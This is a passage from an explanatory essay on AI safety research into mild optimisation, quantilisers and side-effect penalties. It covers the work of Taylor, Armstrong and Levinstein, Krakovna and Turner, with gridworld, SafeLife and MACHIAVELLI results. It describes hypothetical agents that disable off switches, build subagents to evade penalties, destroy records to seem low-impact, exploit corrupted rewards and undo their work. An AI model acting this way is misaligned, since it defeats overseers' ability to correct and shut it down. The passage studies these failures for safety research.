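Part of the disagreement is over terminology. One commenter proposed building satisfaction into the utility function, so that the AI gains nothing from exceeding its target and has no reason to become anything else. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with a bounded utility function. The cauldron example shows why such an agent can still keep working indefinitely if it remains unsure whether it has succeeded.

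Designers need mild optimisation that survives the AI's ability to modify itself and build helpers. An AI with this property, told to paint one car pink, would paint it and stop, without pursuing negligible improvements to its score. It would also count the work of any machine it built as part of its own effort. Mildness would help with other safeguards too. For example, a penalty on side effects may contain a subtle flaw, and an AI that isn't trying as hard as it can to reduce the penalty to zero is less likely to find it.

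### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser comes closest to a formal version of this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper *Quantilizers*, which she wrote as a research fellow there. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions, γ, that people have reason to trust. This might be the actions a person would take in the same position, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If γ contains a thousand equally likely ways of filling a cauldron and q is 0.1, it picks one of the best hundred. The ranking makes it more useful than a copy of a person, and the random choice keeps it from consistently choosing a strange plan that happens to score highest.

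The safety guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Outside the top fraction, Q(a) is zero. Inside it, the quantiliser keeps the relative odds from γ, but these probabilities add up to only q, so it divides them by q to make them add up to 1. An action that straddles the cut-off gets a smaller share. For every action, then,

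Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a would do. People need not know what c is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose a person filling the cauldron has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's chance is at most ten times that, or one in 100,000, and it reaches this limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit is one in 10,000. A maximiser has no such limit because it always takes the action it ranks highest, which may be disastrous.

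Taylor also proved that no other method achieves more expected utility while keeping to the same cost limit for every possible cost function. If a method gave some action a probability above γ(a)/q, all the harm might lie in that action, and the method would exceed the limit. Every method that respects the limit must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantiliser achieves the most expected utility within this constraint by giving the best actions their maximum allowed probability.

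Quantilising handles the problem of delegation better than satisficing does. A satisficer might build a maximiser because that is a good way to meet its threshold, but if people who fill cauldrons hardly ever build maximisers, a quantiliser will hardly ever do so either. MIRI gives a similar example about curing cancer. An AI might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal illness, and this might score highly on its badly specified goal, but a quantiliser would be unlikely to choose it if it is very rare under γ. The protection lasts only as long as such actions stay rare under γ. If people came to hand most of their work to powerful AI agents, a distribution copied from them would make delegation common.

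Random choice can also protect an AI against false measurements, as when the robot held its block where the cameras saw it in the slot. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. A maximiser seeks the state with the highest reported reward, where the signal may be wrong. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states that report a reward of at least δ. If n states qualify and k of them are corrupt and truly worth nothing, its average true reward is at least (1 − k/n) × δ. With 1,000 such states, 50 of them corrupt, and δ = 0.9, the guaranteed average is 0.855 out of a possible 1. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent can't stay in the high-reward states and has to spend most of its time elsewhere.

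### What the bound leaves out

The bound is relative to the trusted distribution, γ. If γ carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 may carry a 10 per cent risk. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers, among other decision rules, using a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. A uniform distribution does not reflect human caution, so the quantiliser inherits none. If most of the high-scoring options involve gaining power, a random choice among them usually will too.

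Even a distribution of ordinary human actions can be a poor guide. A small act may have huge good or bad consequences that nobody can foresee. When a person acts, these might balance out on average. Taylor found that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, because a quantiliser might keep or multiply the harms without the benefits that balanced them.

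Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes six separate choices, a sequence of six actions can become up to 10^6 times as likely as it was under γ, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a near certainty. This happens only if the actions cause harm in combination. If each action does separate harm, the expected total stays within ten times the total expected under γ. In an example of Taylor's, a program buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as software. Each trade is ordinary, but the sequence could encode a dangerous AI. Quantilising once, over complete plans for the whole job, restores the original limit but requires the AI to compare those plans.

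The most serious limitation for a superhuman task is that γ must contain actions good enough to succeed. Suppose one human plan in a billion would produce two strawberries with matching cells. To have a good chance of picking that plan, a quantiliser needs q to be about one in a billion, and the upper bound on its expected harm is then a billion times the expected harm of γ. That bound is useless against any disaster that people would cause more often than once in a billion attempts. If no human plan would work, no value of q helps, because a quantiliser never takes an action to which γ gives zero probability.

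Choosing q therefore means trading usefulness against protection. In another invented example, success is worth 1 and acting directly from γ has an expected hidden cost of 0.001.

| q | Chance of success | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Of the three, q = 0.1 is best here. If the AI could barely improve on people, it would do better to imitate them (q = 1). Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, where a modest improvement is valuable. Many useful tasks may be like this, but the strawberry task was chosen because it isn't.

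A designer could easily build a rough version by drawing ten plans from a model trained to imitate people, scoring them and carrying out the best. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely to be carried out as it was under the model, because its chance of appearing among ten draws is at most ten times its chance of appearing in one. But finding a one-in-a-billion plan this way would take about a billion draws, and the AI would have to evaluate each one.

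Training a system to be a quantiliser, so that it searches efficiently and still keeps to the limit, is harder. In the comments on a recent proposal from Forethought, a research organisation, one of the proposers called it an open problem. The proposal is for risk-averse AIs, which value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a modest guaranteed gain to a small chance of an enormous one, which might make rebellion unattractive. But it would still maximise expected utility. In the cauldron case, the value of a full cauldron is fixed at 1 and only the probability that it is full can rise, so diminishing returns on resources would not by themselves make the broomstick stop.

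### Bounded goals with unbounded subgoals

Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI turning most available resources into equipment for reaching its goal. His limited-paperclip cases show that this can happen even when the goal is small. An AI that wants only ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, can still become more certain that there are ten. An AI asked for exactly one million has no reason to make extra paperclips, but it still has a reason to count again, because it might have hallucinated the result or misremembered it. To count more reliably, it needs better instruments and more computers, which require materials and energy. These subgoals have no natural limit, even though the original goal was finite.

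The same can happen when the goal is to answer a question. In Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, an AI asked to settle a famous problem in mathematics converts the solar system into computing equipment to work on it. The answer would fit on one line, but nobody knows in advance how much computing is needed to find it.

A threshold on an AI's main goal does not automatically limit its subprocesses. Arbital asks whether any subprocess tries to improve something, such as its use of memory, "as far as possible". A broomstick that needs only a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron might still contain a memory manager that tries to save memory without limit. If the memory manager can acquire hardware or rewrite code, the broomstick's modest goal gives little protection.

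Designers could pass limits down along with the subgoals. Suppose filling the cauldron takes five independent steps that must all succeed. If each has a 99 per cent chance, the whole job has about a 95 per cent chance (0.99^5), so the broomstick can stop improving each step at 99 per cent. This works well for short jobs, but with 500 steps, each needs a success rate of about 99.99 per cent for the same overall chance. A job with a million such steps, perhaps copying a strawberry cell by cell, allows each step only about one failure in 20 million attempts. At that level a satisficing component may have to work almost as hard as a maximising one. Checks that catch and repair mistakes would relax the requirement, but the checks also need limits.

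### Satisficing in trained systems

Most of this theory concerns idealised agents with explicit utility functions. LessWrong's account of mild optimisation recommends studying agents with unlimited computing power because the crucial failure, an AI building something that optimises harder than itself, seemed difficult to produce in the machine-learning systems of the time. By 2025, researchers were testing language models for cruder forms of excess. BioBlue, a set of tests based on ideas from biology and economics that LessWrong lists under March 2025, found systematic failures resembling those of a runaway optimiser. These failures may have a different cause, since a language model may keep repeating an action after it stops being useful because it is continuing a pattern in its own recent output, without calculating how to gain the last fraction of a per cent.

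In December 2025, Roland Pihlakas set out a research agenda for training AIs on goals that work more like bodily needs. Its two principles are diminishing returns and homeostasis, the regulation that keeps something like body temperature within a healthy range. A broomstick with a homeostatic goal would lose points for an overfull cauldron as well as an empty one, so it would have a reason to stop pouring. But it could still keep checking the level, since it would never be certain that the water was within the range.

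Having several such needs at once, as Pihlakas also recommends, could reduce repeated checking. A broomstick that must also sweep the floor and keep the fire going has less time for those tasks if it inspects the cauldron for the hundredth time. People may be able to leave a finished job alone largely because they have other things to do. But this restraint lasts only while another need is worth more than another look. Once the cauldron is full, the floor is clean and the fire is burning well, the broomstick might go back to checking all three.

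## Penalising side effects

A broomstick that stops at the right moment can still break things on its way to the cauldron. To prevent this, researchers have looked for an impact measure, a general formula that scores how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts this from the reward for the task:

score = task reward − λ × impact.

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily impact counts.

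Penalising side effects is more flexible than banning them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that can walk around a vase as it crosses a room and a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

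### How much to penalise

Suppose the broomstick has two routes to the well. Route A goes around the workshop, with a reward of 1 and an impact of 0.2. Route B is quicker but goes through the shelves, with a reward of 1.1 and an impact of 0.6. Doing nothing scores 0.

| λ | Route A: 1 − 0.2λ | Route B: 1.1 − 0.6λ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.04 | Route B |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Route A |
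| 6 | −0.2 | −2.5 | Do nothing |

Route B scores highest when λ is below 0.25, and route A scores highest when λ is between 0.25 and 5. Above 5, both routes score less than zero, so the broomstick stays where it is. Paralysis here comes from setting λ too high, and the designer can end it by lowering λ, but risks lowering it too far.

Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version of the upper limit in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Each action has a ratio, which is the reward it gains over a safe default divided by its impact. Once λ reaches the largest of these ratios, the agent always picks the default. In the example the ratios are 1/0.2 = 5 and 1.1/0.6 ≈ 1.8, so the limit is 5. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that every action except the default has some measured impact. If the measure gave a tempting but harmful action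 an impact of zero, no value of λ would stop it.

One way to find a good setting is to start with λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that designers might take a million small steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and that the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Suppose route B earns 4 instead of 1.1. No setting then makes the broomstick take route A, because route B beats route A whenever λ is below 7.5 and beats doing nothing whenever λ is below about 6.7. If a designer lowers λ from 10, the broomstick stays still until λ falls below about 6.7, then takes route B straight through the shelves.

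Armstrong and Levinstein therefore recommend capping the task reward at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. If no route can earn more than 1.1, route B can't earn enough to make up for its damage. The cap does not address another of their worries, which is that some jobs may have no useful low-impact action, because people will report and discuss the mere fact that the AI did something. This could affect economic policy or the later development of AI.

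### The world without the AI

Any impact measure has to compare the world with some alternative. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine sending the AI's activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI has a low impact if the future looks much the same whether the signal gets through or the gas blocks it. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that nobody can see whether it is on. Otherwise people's reactions to a running AI would count as impact before it had decided anything.

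At the level of atoms, every action changes everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a huge and varied list of coarser facts, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible combination of values for the whole list, the impact is

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

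The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure these facts. The hope is that it could not seize power without disturbing many items on the list. Designers have to leave out facts that would directly reveal the AI, such as its own electricity use, though they could include the electricity use of a whole county.

Because the formula compares probabilities, it leaves out accidents that the AI could not foresee. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this leads the voter to choose Alice over Bob, which decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the choice of breakfast hardly changes the estimated probabilities.

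Taking only the largest difference can miss a large change that is spread over many combinations. Suppose a billion combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different billion are equally likely with it. The AI has changed everything, yet no single probability has moved by more than one in a billion. Adding up the differences would reveal the change, but would also count a great many trivial ones. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula might work but do not settle on one.

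They also suggest measuring how hard the AI's presence would be to detect. If a person lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little impact. Likewise, an AI has a low impact if an ideal observer fifty years later would need to examine a great deal of evidence to tell whether it had ever been on.

### Deliberate loopholes

An AI that strictly obeyed such a measure would be safe but nearly useless. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore deliberately add exceptions to it, arguing that people can describe the good effect they want much better than all the bad effects they fear.

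The simplest exemption from the penalty covers the AI's output. The AI sends one message, O, and the formula compares the world where the AI is on with the world where it is off, assuming that O was sent in both. If the AI is off, a backup device sends a random message, so any message is possible in either world. The AI then has no reason to influence the world except through the message, but the message can be as dangerous as it would be without the penalty.

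A narrower gap in the penalty exempts only success at the task. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock has outperformed all the others a year later, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI has to keep its impact low compared with a world in which the announcement followed a random pick. That world is not far-fetched, since a random pick has a one in a thousand chance of being the best stock. The AI can therefore make success likely, but only at tasks where a random choice has a realistic chance of succeeding. Random messages have practically no chance of containing instructions for copying a strawberry cell by cell, so this gap has much the same limitation as the quantiliser.

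One proposal uses two AIs to deflect an asteroid with a laser. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser misses whatever coordinate Alice gives, so giving the correct one changes almost nothing and she is free to do so. The same is true for Bob. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. Neither has a reason to escape or to hide something dangerous in its coordinate, since that would have an impact even if the other AI were off.

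The scheme depends on neither AI finding out about the other. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to plan for a world it could see was not the real one. Armstrong and Levinstein regard the robots' behaviour in that case as undefined. The scheme also shows how several low-impact AIs could together produce a large effect that nobody intended. The suggested remedy is to make each AI indifferent to what the others do. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch, and observe that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

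### Counting lost options

Later researchers looked for measures they could test on simple learning agents. Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, started from the idea that harm usually removes options. For example, once a vase is broken, no plan that needs the vase can work.

Their basic quantity is reachability. If the best route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

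R(x; y) = the average of γ^N,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to a baseline state s′, which is 1 − R(s; s′) when the agent is in state s. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After breaking one vase, the agent could break a hundred more at no extra cost.

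Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over every state z in the environment:

impact = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

Suppose there are four states, each with a reachability of 0.9 from the baseline. An action that makes one state unreachable has an impact of 0.9/4 = 0.225. Making two unreachable doubles the impact to 0.45, so the penalty grows with the damage.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the score for an action is

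R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅),

where R(s, a) is now the task reward. Nobody knows how to write down the correct goal, but an action that wrecks a factory's equipment makes a great many goals harder to achieve, and the correct goal is probably among them. Protecting random goals may therefore protect the right one too.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well, to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. However, penalising gains also reduces the agent's incentive to make improvements that people would welcome.

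### Choosing a baseline

How these penalties behave depends heavily on what the agent compares the world with.

| Baseline | Comparison | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Stopping other people from changing things |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing the good that the task did |
| Inaction at each step | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring some delayed harm |

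Penalising an agent for differences from the starting state gives it a reason to prevent changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. They trained agents for 10,000 rounds and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility penalties with a starting-state baseline scored 0. These agents took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

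Comparing with inaction from the start fixes this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the agent then has to predict what would have happened if it had never acted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this becomes hard when chance is involved. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will walk into a room and knock over a vase. The agent should let the vase break in those cases and keep it safe in the rest, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulation can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how to do that in the real world.

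The baseline of inaction from the start also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Agents with the standard form of relative reachability took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put the vase back to break. An AI that used this baseline and had cured a patient would similarly have a reason to make the patient ill again.

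Comparing with inaction at each step removes this incentive, since the agent is penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the points. But this comparison misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after that step, and on every later step it would break whether or not the agent did anything more. Both teams therefore have the agent simulate what would happen if it acted now and then stopped, and compare that with what would happen if it had stopped one step earlier, which requires a good model of the world.

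The simulation still misses some cases. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and an open door will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. In another example, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a crash.

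The future-task method of 2020 goes back to inaction from the start. It rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other jobs:

extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × average of γ^max(N_i, N′_i).

Here β sets the weight, F(i) is the probability that people will ask for job i next, and D is 1 if the current job has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. N_i is the number of steps the agent would need to do job i, and N′_i is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent earns nothing extra for making a job easier than it would have been by default. If the person would have eaten the sushi, N′_i is infinite for any job that needs it, so that job's term is zero and the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance, where the method gives the same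 incentives as relative reachability, this removes the incentive to interfere.

One proposal for stopping the agent from undoing its work is to reward the result instead of the act. For example, an agent that has moved a vase out of danger will not put it back if it earns points for as long as the vase is intact. The designer must then specify which effects belong to the task, but this is easier than listing every effect that does not.

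*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the AI compares whole plans with inaction over a limited period. The AI would then have reason to close a door behind it, but not to reverse something it did years ago, which other people may have come to rely on. The penalty would not cover harm that appears after the period ends.

### Results in gridworlds

The gridworlds are historical tests of very simple agents, but they isolate each mistake clearly. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The agent can't restore the starting position after either route because it ends up on the far side of the box. The simple unreachability penalty was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability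 or attainable utility, the agent took the longer route with all three baselines.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. The agents had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three. The full method passed all five, and each of four variants that changed one design choice failed at least one. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same options.

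The off-switch test shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The measured impact is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being off. The successful agent used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, which made the difference visible.

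Paralysis appeared here too. Reaching the goal ended the round, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals, and the scaled impact of finishing was exactly 1. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, and at those settings the agents never finished.

These successes depended partly on how the researchers chose the penalty's weight. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best true performance, a measure that counted harms the agent's reward left out. Designers who could measure all those harms would hardly need a general penalty. For the future-task method, the researchers chose more realistically, taking the highest weight that still let the agent finish its job.

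The table shows the average number of unwanted events per round for a version of that method which uses a small neural network to estimate its values. The last two columns give results for puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
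| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

An exact version of the method with the baseline had no unwanted events in the first four environments, but it ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. The approximation could handle that puzzle, but it left about one box trapped per round.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on the Game of Life in which an agent moves around a large grid, creating or destroying cells for points. Fragile green patterns represent everything the reward leaves out. The game has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has moved on.

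In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four kinds of SafeLife level. They measured side effects by comparing the positions of green cells at the end of a round with where those cells would have been without the agent. Their method used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network that had learned to compress each view of the game into one number. The table compares its results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

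| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near random sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Side effects fell in every task, and reward fell in only one. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must always reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agents' learning. If so, the benefit might disappear for an agent that already played perfectly.

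A cruder penalty for changing any cell from its starting value often prevented more side effects in levels where little changed by itself, but the agent earned less reward. Near the random sources, where the world kept changing whatever the agent did, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

The results were also fragile. In a second set of runs on the first task, the method left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. Adding more auxiliary goals made the method perform worse, which surprised the researchers. They had raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so the main comparison gives little evidence of how the agents would behave in unfamiliar ones.

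### A test with language models

Nobody can compute the reachability of every state for an agent that works with text. Overman and Bayati keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from five copies of a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rate each possible action on criteria such as harm, honesty and fairness. The impact of an action is the total difference between its five scores and those of a cautious default action. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates how useful each action is.

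They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with human labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and theft. The games often have no option to do nothing, so the default was the action with the fewest violations, as judged by separate calls to the larger model. λ started at 0 and changed after every action:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (violation − target rate).

With a target of 5 per cent, an avoidable violation raises λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps cancel the increase from one violation. The results below are averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

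| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by more than a quarter. This is a practical way to set λ, because the system finds its own balance between recklessness and paralysis. But it has to make mistakes to do so, since λ keeps falling until the next violation pushes it up again. The method therefore suits harms that are small, frequent and easy to notice, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The scores also contain a good deal of human moral judgement, unlike the random goals of the earlier work.

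### Taking the penalty too far

A powerful optimiser might work as hard on reducing the penalty as on completing the task. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, an AI that has copied its strawberry still has some impact, and each further reduction improves its score. If the measure is detectability, removing evidence lowers the penalty, so the AI might destroy its records or stop people from talking about what they saw.

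Comparing with inaction at each step helps here, because doing nothing then has an impact of zero, the lowest possible. Once the job is over, the AI has nothing to gain by tidying up. But it also has no reason to close the door in the earlier example, so this fix brings back the problem with delayed harm. Designers could instead count any impact below some threshold as zero, but many small effects could then add up unnoticed. Mild optimisation would make the AI search less hard for ways around the penalty, without changing the formula.

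Acting through other machines is harder to prevent. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's result that an agent can get around a penalty on gaining abilities, but not one on losing them, by building a subagent, a separate machine that acts on its own. The agent could build a powerful subagent that it does not control and remain as weak as before, so its own Q-values would barely change while the subagent took over the workshop. A subagent can therefore defeat attainable utility preservation's penalty on gains, which is the part that protects the off switch.

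A measure of changes in the whole world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's, would count what the subagent did. But it needs a list of the changes that matter, and the physical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In an example that Naiff and Goel repeat, an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would be a trivial effect compared with moving that much mass. Somebody has to tell the AI that people matter more than orbits, which is one reason some researchers doubt that any impact measure can be safe and useful without depending on human values.

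## Whether a small footprint can be defined without human values

The second premise of the narrow-task reply is that people can specify a task without specifying all human values. Yudkowsky himself gave a well-known reason to doubt this. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines the Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner chooses "heads" and tosses a coin, the only toss anyone sees comes up heads.

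The owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also avoids nearly every outcome in which the owner presses its Regret Button. A burning beam falls on the owner before they can reach the button.

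If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. The owner could rule that out too, and then rule out waiting until a rescue worker carries out her body. Each new rule records one judgement the owner would make on seeing the result, and the list has no obvious end.

A wish to get one's mother out of a burning building is a very local task, involving one person, one building and a few minutes. But which ways of granting it are acceptable depends on many values. The person making the wish wants the mother alive, and also unburned and not terrified. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die while fetching a fireman, though better if it survived. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable for a convicted murderer to die saving her, or for every copy of a piece by Bach to vanish. People don't spell out these preferences when they ask for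 help, because a human rescuer already knows most of them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

If that is right, the second premise is false. But the pump is an extreme case, because it searches everything physically possible and its owner told it that farther is always better. A commenter on the essay points out that people leave burning buildings through rescue far more often than through explosions. The pump's settings decide how much this helps. The chance that an outcome becomes the real one is proportional to

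p × (1 − r),

where p is its ordinary probability and r is the probability that the pump resets it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue has a probability of 0.1 and an explosion that throws her clear has a probability of 0.00001. If the pump accepts any outcome in which she is 100 metres away after 20 minutes, r is the same for both, and a rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. If the pump is a million times readier to accept the explosion because it throws her farther, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

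A quantiliser relies on the same idea. It makes bizarre disasters unlikely but does nothing to prevent ordinary ones, since an ambulance driving away with her body also puts her 100 metres from the building. Even with a mild search, the goal has to specify at least that she is alive.

### Big changes and bad changes

Arbital's *Low impact* describes a more hopeful possibility. Suppose we represent the world as a long list of variables. The set that people care about is complicated, so a list of the ones an AI must leave alone would have gaps, and more would appear whenever the AI became able to affect something new. The rule "change as little as possible" might be much simpler, perhaps simple enough to learn with a manageable amount of training. An AI that avoided all big changes would avoid the harmful ones without knowing which they were.

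Any such measure has to deal with chaos. A butterfly's wingbeat can alter the weather everywhere a year later, so a simple count of physical changes might score it as highly as a hurricane. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raises this problem in an interview with Krakovna, who worked on relative reachability. The measure should give a higher score to an AI that deliberately steered a hurricane into a city than to the butterfly, whose score should be low. Counting only foreseeable changes would separate the two, but Arbital raises the concern that an AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt.

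The consequences of success are harder to handle. A cure for cancer makes patients feel better, lowers hospitals' income and raises the world's population. An AI trying to minimise all these changes might kill enough other people to keep the death rate constant. Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would exempt too much. If the AI painted cars pink using microscopic machines that copy themselves, the exemption would cover the copying as well as the drivers' surprise. People make a value judgement when they accept the surprise but not the copying.

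Arbital considers whether an AI could separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones without human values, by causing only the typical consequences of a task. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice its new colour, while few lead to machines that spread. But if people ask the AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, they want it to release less radioactivity than a typical shutdown does.

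The burning building raises a similar problem. The mother dies if the AI does nothing, so a measure that compares the outcome with what would have happened without the AI's action counts her survival, and everything she does afterward, as a change. An AI that had to get her outside with the smallest possible impact would have a reason to bring out her dead body. Adding "alive" to the goal solves this problem by writing one human value into it.

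### Shah's three-way conflict

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a general claim of this kind in online discussions of Turner's attainable utility preservation. He thinks an impact measure can hardly have all three of these properties:

- it does not depend on human values;
- it is safe, in that it rules out every catastrophic plan;
- it is useful, in that the AI can still do worthwhile things.

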